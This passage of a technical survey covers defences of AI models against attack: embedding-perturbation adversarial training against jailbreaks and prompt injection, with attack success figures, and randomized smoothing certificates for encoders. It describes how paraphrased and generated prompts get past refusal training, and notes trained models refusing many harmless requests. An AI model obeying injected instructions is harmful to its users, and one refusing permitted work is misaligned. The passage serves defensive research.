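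The model is one layer of linear self-attention, which omits the nonlinear steps of a real transformer, with an embedding matrix W in front. Training perturbs each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last M raw inputs by up to ρ each, as a stand-in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that, up to constant factors, the trained model's expected error under attack satisfies

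$$\text{error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

The σ's are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs along each of its main directions. The bound falls as ε grows, and it rises if W stretches some directions much more than others. For example, with ε = 0.5 and two singular values, the fraction is 1.9 if both are 1, but 41 if they are 1.5 and 0.5, which have the same average.

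The proof simplifies the problem by replacing the training loss with an upper bound, assuming a special pattern for the initial parameters, and requiring embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs. More importantly, this model has no vocabulary. The test-time attacker can move an input anywhere in a ball, so the theorem shows that robustness carries over from one continuous space to another, but doesn't explain how it would carry over to isolated tokens.

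The bound can also favour a useless model. With W fixed, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero, like a chatbot that refuses every request, can't be misled.

Fu and Wang used the theory to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the variance of the singular values. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of a reference model. On Vicuna-7B, CAT lowered this win rate from 77% to 37%, while ER-CAT lowered it only to 65% but gave slightly weaker robustness. On Llama 3.1 8B, ER-CAT had a lower win rate than CAT, 30% against 46%.

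This is weak evidence for the role of singular values. ER-CAT also weighted the harmful-request term at 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, which could explain some of the better answers. Changing the weight of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1 made no consistent difference.

### Gains against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT increased average robustness to text attacks in every model they trained. CAPO made one model, Phi-3-mini, resist all the attacks in the main test. But the tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

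Results for the same attack can also differ greatly between research groups. In one attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Xhonneux and colleagues report that this attack succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, both on Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues tested the released models and found nearly the reverse, 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT.

The models' refusals depended partly on the style of a request. The requests in the training data are mostly blunt commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models tended to refuse commands, including harmless ones, but accept the same requests when worded politely.

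MixAT combines the two kinds of training to address this. It rewrites a harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase, then perturbs the paraphrase's token embeddings, so the ball is centered on the paraphrase instead of the original request. Half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests. Dékány and colleagues tested each model with direct requests and six kinds of attack, and counted a request as broken if any of these worked. The first figure in each cell below is the share of requests broken, where lower is better. The second is the share the model answered of 250 harmless requests, many of which sound suspicious.

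| Model | No defence | CAT | LAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% / 99% | 68% / 50% | 98% / 93% | 78% / 94% | 15% / 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% / 98% | 83% / 48% | 68% / 84% | 70% / 84% | 25% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% / 99% | 93% / 52% | 75% / 79% | 85% / 72% | 15% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% / 99% | 83% / 42% | not tested | 100% / 92% | 8% / 47% |

Training on paraphrases alone or on perturbed embeddings alone left models vulnerable on most requests, but combining the two worked much better. More frequent refusals could explain part of the gain, since three of the four models refused over half of the harmless requests after MixAT training. Refusals can't explain all of it, because those models refused about as many after CAT training and remained far easier to break. The LAT column may understate how well that method works. The LAT version of Llama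 3 that its developers released scored 40% / 64%, and Dékány and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result with the public code.

Robustness also depends on how paraphrases and perturbed embeddings are combined. Alternating between them, without ever perturbing a paraphrase, left 37.5% of requests breakable on Llama 3, compared with 25% for MixAT. Generating all the attacks in advance on the original model left 52.5% breakable. Adding some optimised suffixes to MixAT's training mix lowered its figure to 15%, but raised the cost of training from about $8 to $64.

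*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), keeps the embedding attack but changes how training averages the losses, giving more weight to the examples the model handles worst. On Mistral 7B, average attack success fell from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT and from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO. These averages leave out the three attacks that beat CAT most often in Dékány and colleagues' tests, all of which use a language model to rewrite the request. One version of the method reduced attack success to 0% on Llama 3 8B, but the resulting model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions.

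### Prompts unlike the training data

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation of these failures in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Adversarial training may fail to find the worst perturbation near each training prompt, or the training prompts may not represent what people could write. Perturbing embeddings addresses the first problem, but a translated or reworded request can lie so far from every training prompt that a better search around those prompts won't find it.

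To test this, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, the model generates many natural-looking prompts that could have led to that answer. Against CAT on Llama 3 8B, optimised suffixes had a 4% success rate and automated rewriting 13%, but the generated prompts succeeded for 88% of the 100 harmful behaviours tested. They succeeded for 94% against LAT and 77% against MixAT trained with suffixes. In Dékány and colleagues' own tests, this version of MixAT had let through only 15% on the same base model. The two tests used different requests and judges, but much of the increase comes from a kind of attack that the earlier test didn't include.

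Hu and colleagues then added generated prompts to the training data. They produced 1,000 for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective and applied CAT to them. They also removed the limit on ε, so only the number of gradient steps restricted the perturbation. This method, DAT, reduced the share of behaviours that at least one attack could break to 36% on Llama 3 8B and 18% on Qwen2.5 14B. Llama 3 answered 46% of harmless requests after DAT, the same rate as after CAT.

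The experiment also provides some of the best evidence in favour of perturbing embeddings. An attack that tries many random variations of a prompt succeeded on 88% of behaviours when the model was trained on the generated prompts without perturbation, and on none when perturbation was added.

DAT's result needs some caution because the generated test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts. A new source of natural prompts could expose another gap. Hu and colleagues prove that the average loss on real harmful prompts differs from the average loss on generated ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε here measures how much the generator's prompts differ from real ones. The value of ε for human language is unknown, and a bound on the average loss doesn't guarantee anything about a single prompt.

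### A test on prompt injection

The clearest negative result concerns a different attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or document and an AI agent that reads it carries out the instruction. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perturbed embeddings help against this attack, using Llama 3.1 8B.

The baseline used fixed text. It inserted instructions into documents with a simple template and trained the model to prefer answers that ignored them. The continuous version added ten free vectors to each injected instruction and adjusted them by gradient steps to make the model follow the instruction. Testing three positions for the vectors with either five or ten steps gave six configurations.

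| Training | Successful injections, 5 steps | Successful injections, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors scattered through the instruction | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Vectors between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Vectors at the end of the instruction | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The undefended model followed 98.1% of the injections, and the model trained on fixed text followed 1.8%. All six continuous configurations protected the model, but none did better than training on fixed text, which takes less computation. More steps improved protection at every position but also damaged the model's other abilities. With ten steps and vectors between sentences, the score on a broad knowledge test fell to 25.9%, from 46.5% for the undefended model.

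This result covers one model, one training loss and a test with six fixed templates. When attackers could keep refining an injection against the winning baseline, they succeeded in 84.6% to 95.1% of test cases. Chen and colleagues report no such adaptive attacks on the six continuous versions, so a version that lost narrowly on the fixed templates might have done better or worse than the baseline against them.

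A stronger search over real text did help against adaptive attacks. For each training example, one language model proposed injections and another scored them, over 240 attempts. With the training loss unchanged, this reduced the success rates of three adaptive attacks to between 23.5% and 31.9%. A new loss, which ties the model to the original's behaviour on clean documents instead of injected ones, reduced them further, to between 7.0% and 12.3%.

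The training took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, far more than CAT needs for a model of similar size. But other developers can reuse the injections found during training. Chen and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on those injections in seven hours on eight GPUs, and the same three attacks then succeeded at most 13.3% of the time. The compute required is therefore a weaker reason to avoid training on real text than it was in 2024.

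Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that generate answers, and the encoders that search engines use to find documents have been studied less. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), earlier research had not studied PGD on token embeddings as a defence for these encoders. The closest work used one-step perturbations to improve search results and did not study resistance to attack.

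## How does averaging over random noise bound the movement of an embedding?

Adversarial training makes embeddings harder to move, but it sets no proven limit on how far an attack can move them. Randomized smoothing proves such a limit for networks of any size or design. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs each copy through the network and combines the outputs. A small attack hardly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can change the combined output only by a limited amount. The guarantee covers only the combined output, and the original network stays as easy to attack as before.

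The noise is Gaussian, meaning each pixel value gets its own random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For a 224 × 224 colour image and σ = 0.5, the noise has an L2 norm of about 194, while most of the attacks covered here have a norm below 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the attack.

### Smoothing a classifier

The method is easiest to follow for a classifier. Given an image x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the network picks most often for noisy copies of x. Suppose the network picks "dog" for a share p of the copies, with p above one half. An attacker adds a change δ to the image, so the noisy copies now scatter around x + δ. Certifying the prediction requires a bound on how far the share of "dog" answers can fall.

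The proof assumes nothing about the network except p, so it has to consider the worst network that fits. That network divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and answers "dog" on the side the attack moves away from. Only the noise along δ now matters, which turns a problem with 150,528 dimensions into a problem with one. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation, so that Φ(1.28) = 0.90 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the clean image, and after the attack the share of "dog" answers is

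$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as the attack is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64. If p_A is a lower bound on the share of the leading class and p_B is an upper bound on the share of any other class, the radius is R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius these shares alone can certify, because a network with a flat decision boundary can have the same shares and fail just beyond R.

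More noise increases σ but usually lowers p, since the network has to recognise a dog through the noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues added adversarial training, attacking the average output over several noisy copies. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the unsmoothed network, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. Training doesn't provide a guarantee by itself, but it raises p, which increases the radius that the proof guarantees.

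### Averaging embeddings

An encoder produces no classes to vote on, so the smoothed encoder averages the embeddings of the noisy copies:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\eta)\big],$$

where η is the noise and 𝔼 is the average over it. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, prove that if every embedding has length 1, then

$$\|\hat f(x)-\hat f(x')\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|x-x'\|.$$

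The smoothed encoder has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.80/σ, even if the original encoder has none worth using.

The proof starts by moving the image a tiny distance in some direction v, where v has length 1. Images ahead of the movement become more likely as noisy copies, and images behind become less likely. For Gaussian noise, the average embedding therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta\cdot v)\,f(x+\eta)\big].$$

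The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, and f always has length 1, so this rate is at most 𝔼|η·v| / σ². The noise along a single direction, η·v, is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Dividing by σ² gives the constant √(2/π)/σ, and adding up the changes along the straight line from x to x′ gives the bound.

The bound doesn't include the number of pixels or the number of entries in the embedding. Pautov and colleagues point out that extending the classifier proof in the obvious way would have brought in the length of the whole noise vector, which grows with the input dimension. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the constant would then be about 388/σ, far too large to be useful.

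Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, prove a somewhat stronger bound by comparing the two clouds of noisy images directly. Where the clouds overlap, they contribute equally to both averages, so only the part that doesn't overlap can move the embedding:

$$\|\hat f(x)-\hat f(x')\| \;\le\; 2\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|x-x'\|}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right).$$

For σ = 0.5 and an attack of size 0.25, this gives a bound of 0.395, and the Lipschitz constant gives 0.399. The difference matters for large attacks. At size 2, the bound in *RetrievalGuard* is 1.91, but the Lipschitz bound is 3.19, which is useless because two vectors of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart. No bound smaller than the one in *RetrievalGuard* could hold for every encoder, because an encoder that maps negative numbers to −1 and positive numbers to 1 reaches it for the inputs x and −x.

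Both bounds grow in proportion to the maximum length of the encoder's embeddings, so an unnormalised encoder may get a very weak guarantee. Averaging also shortens embeddings, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. If the smoothed embedding has length 0.5, a movement of 0.395 could turn it by as much as 52 degrees, compared with 23 degrees if it had length 1. A system that compares directions needs a bound that accounts for this shortening.

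### A bound on cosine similarity

Xia and colleagues derive such a bound in *Feature-Space Smoothing*. They fix the clean image x and give every other image z a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its embedding agrees with that of x:

$$s(z) = \tfrac12\Big(1+\cos\big(f(z),\,f(x)\big)\Big).$$

Let S be the average score of noisy copies of x. If S = 0.97, the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean embeddings is 0.94.

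The derivation relies on a lemma that Salman and colleagues used to reprove the classifier result. The lemma covers any score between 0 and 1, including a yes/no vote. An attack of size ε can lower Φ⁻¹ of the average score by at most ε/σ. The reason is the same as before, because the score that falls fastest is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The average score of noisy copies of the attacked image x′ is therefore at least

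$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The next step turns this score back into a statement about the smoothed embedding. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product, and the average of many dot products with f(x) equals the dot product of the average with f(x). The average score around x′ is thus (1 + f̂(x′)·f(x)) / 2, which gives

$$\hat f(x')\cdot f(x) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1.$$

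To get the cosine similarity, divide the left side by the length of f̂(x′). That length is at most 1, so the division cannot reduce a positive number. Whenever the right side is positive, which happens for ε below σΦ⁻¹(S),

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),\,f(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1.$$

Suppose S = 0.97, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. Then Φ⁻¹(0.97) is 1.88, subtracting ε/σ = 0.5 leaves 1.38, and Φ(1.38) is 0.916. The cosine similarity is therefore at least 2 × 0.916 − 1 = 0.83, so no attack of that size can move the smoothed embedding more than 34 degrees from the clean one. The guaranteed cosine similarity falls to 0.5 at an attack size of 0.60 and to zero at 0.94.

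Knowing S gives a much tighter guarantee. Without an attack, the dot product of the smoothed and clean embeddings is 0.94, and the vector bound allows it to fall by 0.395, which guarantees only about 0.55. The vector bound has to allow for an encoder whose embeddings vary wildly under noise, but a high S rules that out for this image.

Ordinary encoders tend to have a low S because noise disturbs their embeddings. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and train one small network to remove noise from the image and another to correct the resulting embedding. With σ = 0.5, the average radius within which cosine similarity provably stays above 0.5 rose from 0.101 to 0.455 for CLIP, and from 0.009 to 0.363 for a related encoder, EVA-CLIP. Doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increased CLIP's average radius from 0.267 to 0.455 with the added networks, but reduced it from 0.118 to 0.101 without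 them.

The paper's extension of its proof to these networks has a small gap. The second network adds a correction to the embedding, but the printed formula does not rescale the sum to length 1. Without that rescaling, a few long vectors pointing the wrong way could dominate the average, and the step from average cosine to average embedding could fail. Rescaling each vector before averaging would close the gap.

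### Center smoothing

Some outputs, such as sets or sentences, may have no meaningful average. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) requires only a distance between outputs. Its smoothed output is the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

Let R be a radius such that, after any attack of size ε, the ball of radius R around the clean center still contains more than half of the noisy outputs. The new center is the center of the smallest ball containing at least half of those outputs. That ball's radius is at most R, because the ball around the clean center already contains more than half. Since one ball contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, they share at least one output, y. Both centers are within R of y, so by the triangle inequality they are at most 2R apart.

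The same Gaussian calculation as before gives R. A ball that contains a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs before the attack still contains at least half of them afterwards. For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, that share is 69%, and Kumar and Goldstein's margin for sampling error raises it to about 73%.

Computing the smallest ball exactly is infeasible for many distances, so Kumar and Goldstein instead pick the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The ball around that output can be up to twice as large as the smallest one, which weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. They applied this method to a face detector, which outputs a box around each face. In one setting, for attacks of size up to 0.5, the median certificate guaranteed at least 80% overlap between the boxes for the clean and attacked images.

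Cosine distance, or 1 minus cosine similarity, breaks the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from each to the next is 0.29, but the distance from the first to the last is 1. Kumar and Goldstein show that the method still works for distances that break the inequality by a factor of at most 2, which include cosine distance, but the guarantee then weakens to 10R. For embeddings of length 1, it is better to certify Euclidean distance and convert the result to cosine distance.

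### What the three bounds control

The bounds compare different pairs of outputs and need different information about the image. The last column uses σ = 0.5 and an attack of size 0.25.

| Bound | Outputs compared | Information needed about the image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embedding | Smoothed clean and smoothed attacked | None | Distance at most 0.395 |
| Feature-Space Smoothing | Unsmoothed clean and smoothed attacked | S, the average agreement under noise | Cosine at least 0.83 if S = 0.97 |
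| Center smoothing | Center for clean and center for attacked | R, the radius that holds about 73% of noisy outputs | Distance at most 3R |

The first bound holds for every image, so a developer can state it before the system receives any input. It also applies when the system receives an attacked photo, because the smoothed embedding of the clean photo lies within 0.395 of the one the system computed. Feature-Space Smoothing requires S at the clean image, which a system under attack does not receive.

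The cosine bound includes the effect of both smoothing and the attack. Even with no attack, it guarantees only 2S − 1, or 0.94 in the example, because the smoothed and original encoders produce slightly different embeddings. The bound therefore suits a larger model that was trained on the original encoder's embeddings and now receives smoothed ones.

For embeddings of length 1, center smoothing gives a tighter bound than the first one only if R is below about 0.13. A noisy embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the clean one is 0.35 away from it, and an R of 0.35 would guarantee only that the embedding moves by at most 1.05. Center smoothing is more useful when outputs have no maximum length, because one extreme output can move an average a long way but hardly moves the center of a ball that holds half of the outputs.

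### Estimating the average from samples

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a large network, so a program estimates them by running the network on a finite number of noisy copies of the input, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. The estimate may be too high by chance, so a certificate needs a lower confidence bound, a number calculated so that the true value falls below it with probability at most α.

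Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower bound on its share, p. They use fresh copies because a class may have led the first count by luck. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same two-stage procedure to certify whether a perceptual hash, a short code for finding near-copies of an image, reports a match. It computes the bound with the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is exact for counts of yes/no outcomes. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p is about 0.89. For σ = 0.5, using this bound instead of the observed share of 0.9 reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.61. If the bound is no higher than one half, the method abstains.

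Even perfect agreement gives a limited radius. If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies agree is pⁿ. Agreement among all n therefore rules out, at confidence 1 − α, only those values of p for which pⁿ is below α. The lower bound is α^(1/n), and the largest radius that sampling can certify is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius at α = 0.001 |
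|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. With fewer than 10 copies, the lower bound is below one half, so no certificate is possible at this confidence. Sampling reduces the radius less for images on which the network is less sure. For example, when p = 0.9, a normal approximation of the kind used in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives 68% of the ideal radius with 100 copies, 88% with 1,000 and 96% with 10,000.

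An embedding has hundreds of entries to estimate at once, but this costs surprisingly little. Wu and colleagues prove that, for embeddings of length 1 with k entries, the estimated average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln\big((k+1)/\alpha\big)}{3n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least 1 − α. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.01, the error is at most 0.016 for 128 entries and 0.017 for 768. Their retrieval certificate combines several estimated embeddings, so it has to subtract about 0.07 from the margin between the right and wrong matches. With 10,000 copies, it has to subtract about 0.22. They reject an image if nothing is left of the margin, which happened to 4% of otherwise correct images with 100,000 copies and 14% with 10,000.

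Estimating distances introduces a different error, because random variation in an estimated embedding makes its average squared distance to a fixed point larger than the true squared distance. Pautov and colleagues avoid this by computing two independent estimates, subtracting the fixed point from each and taking the dot product of the results. Their method adds samples until it can separate the two nearest classes or reaches a limit of 500,000. It failed to separate them for 1.2% to 3.8% of test images. The failure probabilities add up across classes, so with α = 0.001 and five classes, their formula gives a chance of about 0.6% that the certified radius is too large.

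Attackers can also exploit abstention. Cohen and colleagues' prediction method abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Within the certified radius, an attacker can't change the true majority answer but can push the vote close to a tie. The system estimates that vote from samples, so it may then abstain, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt it.

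### The missing correction in Feature-Space Smoothing

Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies of each image but don't describe a lower confidence bound for it, though they use one for the ordinary smoothed classifier they compare against. The theorem is about the true S, so the published certificates for Feature-Space Smoothing are estimates with no stated probability of being right.

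S is an average of scores between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, applies. With probability at least 1 − α, the true S is at least the estimate minus √(ln(1/α)/2n). For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this correction is 0.019, which lowers an estimate of 0.97 to 0.951 and the guaranteed cosine similarity in the example from 0.83 to 0.75. A sharper version of the inequality, which accounts for how close the estimate is to 1, gives a guaranteed similarity of 0.80.

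The same sharper correction would reduce a certified radius of 0.455, the average for CLIP with the extra networks, to about 0.42. The published radii are probably somewhat too large, but the correction wouldn't change the overall conclusions. It matters more for images with an S very close to 1, where a tiny error in S greatly changes Φ⁻¹(S). The sampling ceiling applies here too, so the corrected formula would never give a Φ⁻¹(S) above 3.2, even if all 10,000 scores were 1. In that case, the uncorrected formula would give an infinite radius.

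There is a larger gap between the certified encoder and the one in use. When Xia and colleagues connect the smoothed encoder to a vision-language model, they average only eight noisy copies. For an embedding with 768 entries and α = 0.001, Wu and colleagues' formula gives an error bound of 2.1, which is more than the largest possible distance between two such averages. Averaging eight copies may still help in practice, and attacks on these models do become less effective, but the certificate applies to an average that the deployed system doesn't reliably compute.

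### The cost of sampling

The vision-language model LLaVA took 0.53 seconds per image with one copy, 0.89 seconds with eight, and 4.04 seconds with 64. The increase from one copy to eight is modest because only the image encoder runs on every copy, while the much larger language model runs once.

Certification takes far longer. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies, and Wu and colleagues needed about 3 minutes with a network of the same design on a different graphics card. Pautov and colleagues report 4.7 seconds at the same sample setting, but with a four-layer network and smaller images. Kumar and Goldstein report 1 to 3 minutes per input for center smoothing. These times are practical for a few hundred test images, or for certifying each photo in a small gallery once, but hardly for every query to a busy search engine.

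*RRISE* (2026) describes several methods that reduce the number of copies. Some stop sampling once the radius estimate has settled, some use fewer copies for easy inputs, and others reuse results from a related classifier. All of them still run noisy copies for each new input. *RRISE* instead predicts the radius with a surrogate model, and this prediction needs a separate error guarantee before it can count as a certificate.

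*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that take less computation. They carry a marginal guarantee, which limits how often they are wrong on average over inputs, whereas Cohen and colleagues' guarantee limits the chance of error for each input separately. The marginal guarantee is weaker, but it may be enough to estimate how robust a system is on typical photos. It is riskier as a defence, because an attacker can look for the inputs on which the substitute fails.

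## When does a bounded embedding guarantee the same match, ranking or answer?

A limit on how far an attack can move an embedding guarantees that a decision stays the same only if the limit is smaller than the margin, which is the distance to the nearest point where the decision would change. How to calculate the margin depends on how the system decides.

### The distance between a photo and the wrong label

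A nearest-prototype classifier changes its answer where two prototypes are equally far away. Let g be the smoothed embedding, c₁ the nearest prototype and c₂ a competitor. In the difference between the two squared distances, the term ‖g‖² cancels, so the difference changes at a steady rate as g moves. The fastest way to shrink it is to move g in the direction from c₁ to c₂. A move of length t in that direction shrinks it by 2t‖c₂ − c₁‖, so it reaches zero at

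$$m = \frac{\|c_2-g\|^2-\|c_1-g\|^2}{2\,\|c_2-c_1\|}.$$

For the photo at (0.8, 0.6), the squared distances to "dog" and "cat" are 0.4 and 0.8, and the prototypes are 1.41 apart, so the margin m is 0.14, as before. Dividing m by the smoothed encoder's Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius for the pixels. With σ = 0.5, the constant is 1.60 and the radius is 0.09. Noise usually shortens the smoothed embedding, which reduces the margin. If the embedding were at (0.4, 0.3), in the same direction, the margin and radius would be half as large.

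Pautov and colleagues combined these two steps for few-shot learning, in which a classifier gets only a few labelled examples of classes that were not in its training data. Their network assigned each image to one of five classes, given one or five examples of each class. Using σ = 1, they certified 500 images from each of three datasets, one of bird species and two of everyday objects.

The paper's preprint squares ‖c₂ − c₁‖ in the denominator of the formula for m, and so does its pseudo-code. This must be a mistake, because the steps of the preprint's proof lead to the unsquared formula. With the square, an embedding that sits on its own prototype gets a margin of 0.5 however close the next prototype is, even if moving 0.1 would reach the boundary. The square understates the margin when prototypes are more than 1 apart, which is harmless, but overstates it when they are closer. Prototypes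 of length 1 are less than 1 apart when their cosine similarity is above 0.5, which could easily be true of similar bird species.

The certificate can also fail when there are more than two classes, because Pautov and colleagues measure the margin only against the second-closest prototype, and the boundary with another prototype may be nearer. Suppose the photo's classifier also has a prototype for "wolf" at (0.98, −0.2). Wolf is now the second-closest prototype, with a cosine similarity of 0.66 against 0.60 for cat. The boundary with wolf is 0.68 away because wolf lies beyond dog, but the boundary with cat is only 0.14 away. A valid certificate has to compute m for every competing prototype and use the smallest value. When the prototypes are about equally far apart, the second-closest one usually has the nearest boundary, so the published results may not change much.

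### Recognising a speaker

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to voices in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*. The system stores one reference embedding per enrolled speaker and assigns a new recording to the nearest one. They bound only the part of the embedding's movement that matters for this decision, rather than the whole movement.

Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from the runner-up's reference embedding to the leader's. The score (1 + f·u)/2 always lies between 0 and 1. If the reference embeddings have length 1, the average score over noisy copies is (1 + m)/2, and the runner-up overtakes the leader when the average falls to one half. The lemma behind the cosine bound limits how fast such an average can fall, which gives

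$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+m}{2}\right).$$

For a margin of 0.14, this gives about 0.18σ, roughly the same as the Lipschitz bound. For a margin of 0.7, it gives 1.04σ, compared with 0.88σ for the Lipschitz bound. Korzh and colleagues report slightly higher certified accuracy than the few-shot method throughout. But they print that method's formula with the squared denominator, which disadvantages it for speakers whose reference embeddings are more than 1 apart. If their code follows the printed formula, part of the improvement comes from that mistake.

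In the main experiment, they enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each and tested three-second clips from 118 speakers. The two encoders identified the speaker in 95.0% and 88.3% of clean clips. With σ = 0.01, the certified radii were only a few thousandths. A clip contains 48,000 sound samples, so a change of norm 0.004 spread evenly over the clip alters each sample by about 0.00002. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, as is usual, that is less than one step of 16-bit audio.

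The stated confidence is a bigger concern. The procedure needs a correct confidence interval for every enrolled speaker and one more for the margin. With K speakers, Korzh and colleagues give the probability that at least one interval is wrong as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1). They use α = 0.001, which gives 67% for 1,118 speakers. The true error rate is probably far lower because the intervals are wide, but a certificate with a stated error probability of 67% guarantees very little. Dividing α by the number of intervals would fix this and make each interval only about 40% wider.

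Their theorem also considers only the second-closest speaker, but with a thousand speakers, any of the others could have a nearer boundary.

For audio, what a certificate guarantees also depends on whether the system adds noise to the waveform or to features computed from it, such as a spectrogram. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that these certify different things, so their radii can't be compared. Processing the sound after adding noise can change the geometry of the perturbation by orders of magnitude. The paper recommends reporting the raw radius, the radius relative to the signal, and how the system sets the volume.

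### Accepting or rejecting a match

Korzh and colleagues' method relies on a runner-up, so it doesn't apply to verification, which uses only a threshold. The cosine bound from Xia and colleagues can handle verification because if an attack can rotate an embedding by at most a given angle, the angle between that embedding and any stored one changes by at most the same amount.

The FaceNet threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.45, or an angle of 63 degrees. The earlier example used σ = 0.5 and S = 0.97, where S is the average agreement between noisy and clean embeddings. With those values, an attack of size 0.25 can turn the embedding by at most 34 degrees. A genuine photo with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the stored one starts 26 degrees away, so the attack can push it to about 60 degrees at most and the system still accepts it. A stranger with a similarity of 0.1 starts 84 degrees away.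 The bound does not rule out an attack that reduces this to about 50 degrees and causes a false match.

The certified radius is 0.31 for accepting the genuine photo but only 0.02 for rejecting the stranger. At a stricter threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.71 (45 degrees), the radius for rejecting the stranger rises to 0.33, but the genuine photo has no certificate. A single certified accuracy for a verification system may therefore not show whether the guarantee covers false matches, which matter most for a door lock, or false rejections.

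### Keeping the right caption on top

When a system ranks captions for an image, every other caption is a competitor. Let $a_y$ be the clean image's cosine similarity to the top caption, $a_k$ its similarity to a competitor, and ρ the similarity between the two captions. For vectors of length 1, the formula for m becomes $(a_y-a_k)/\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. Xia and colleagues express the same boundary as a cosine similarity:

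$$\gamma = \sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

The top caption stays ahead of this competitor as long as the attacked embedding's cosine similarity to the clean one is above γ. To keep first place, it has to stay above the largest γ among all competitors. Combining that with the cosine bound gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\right)\right).$$

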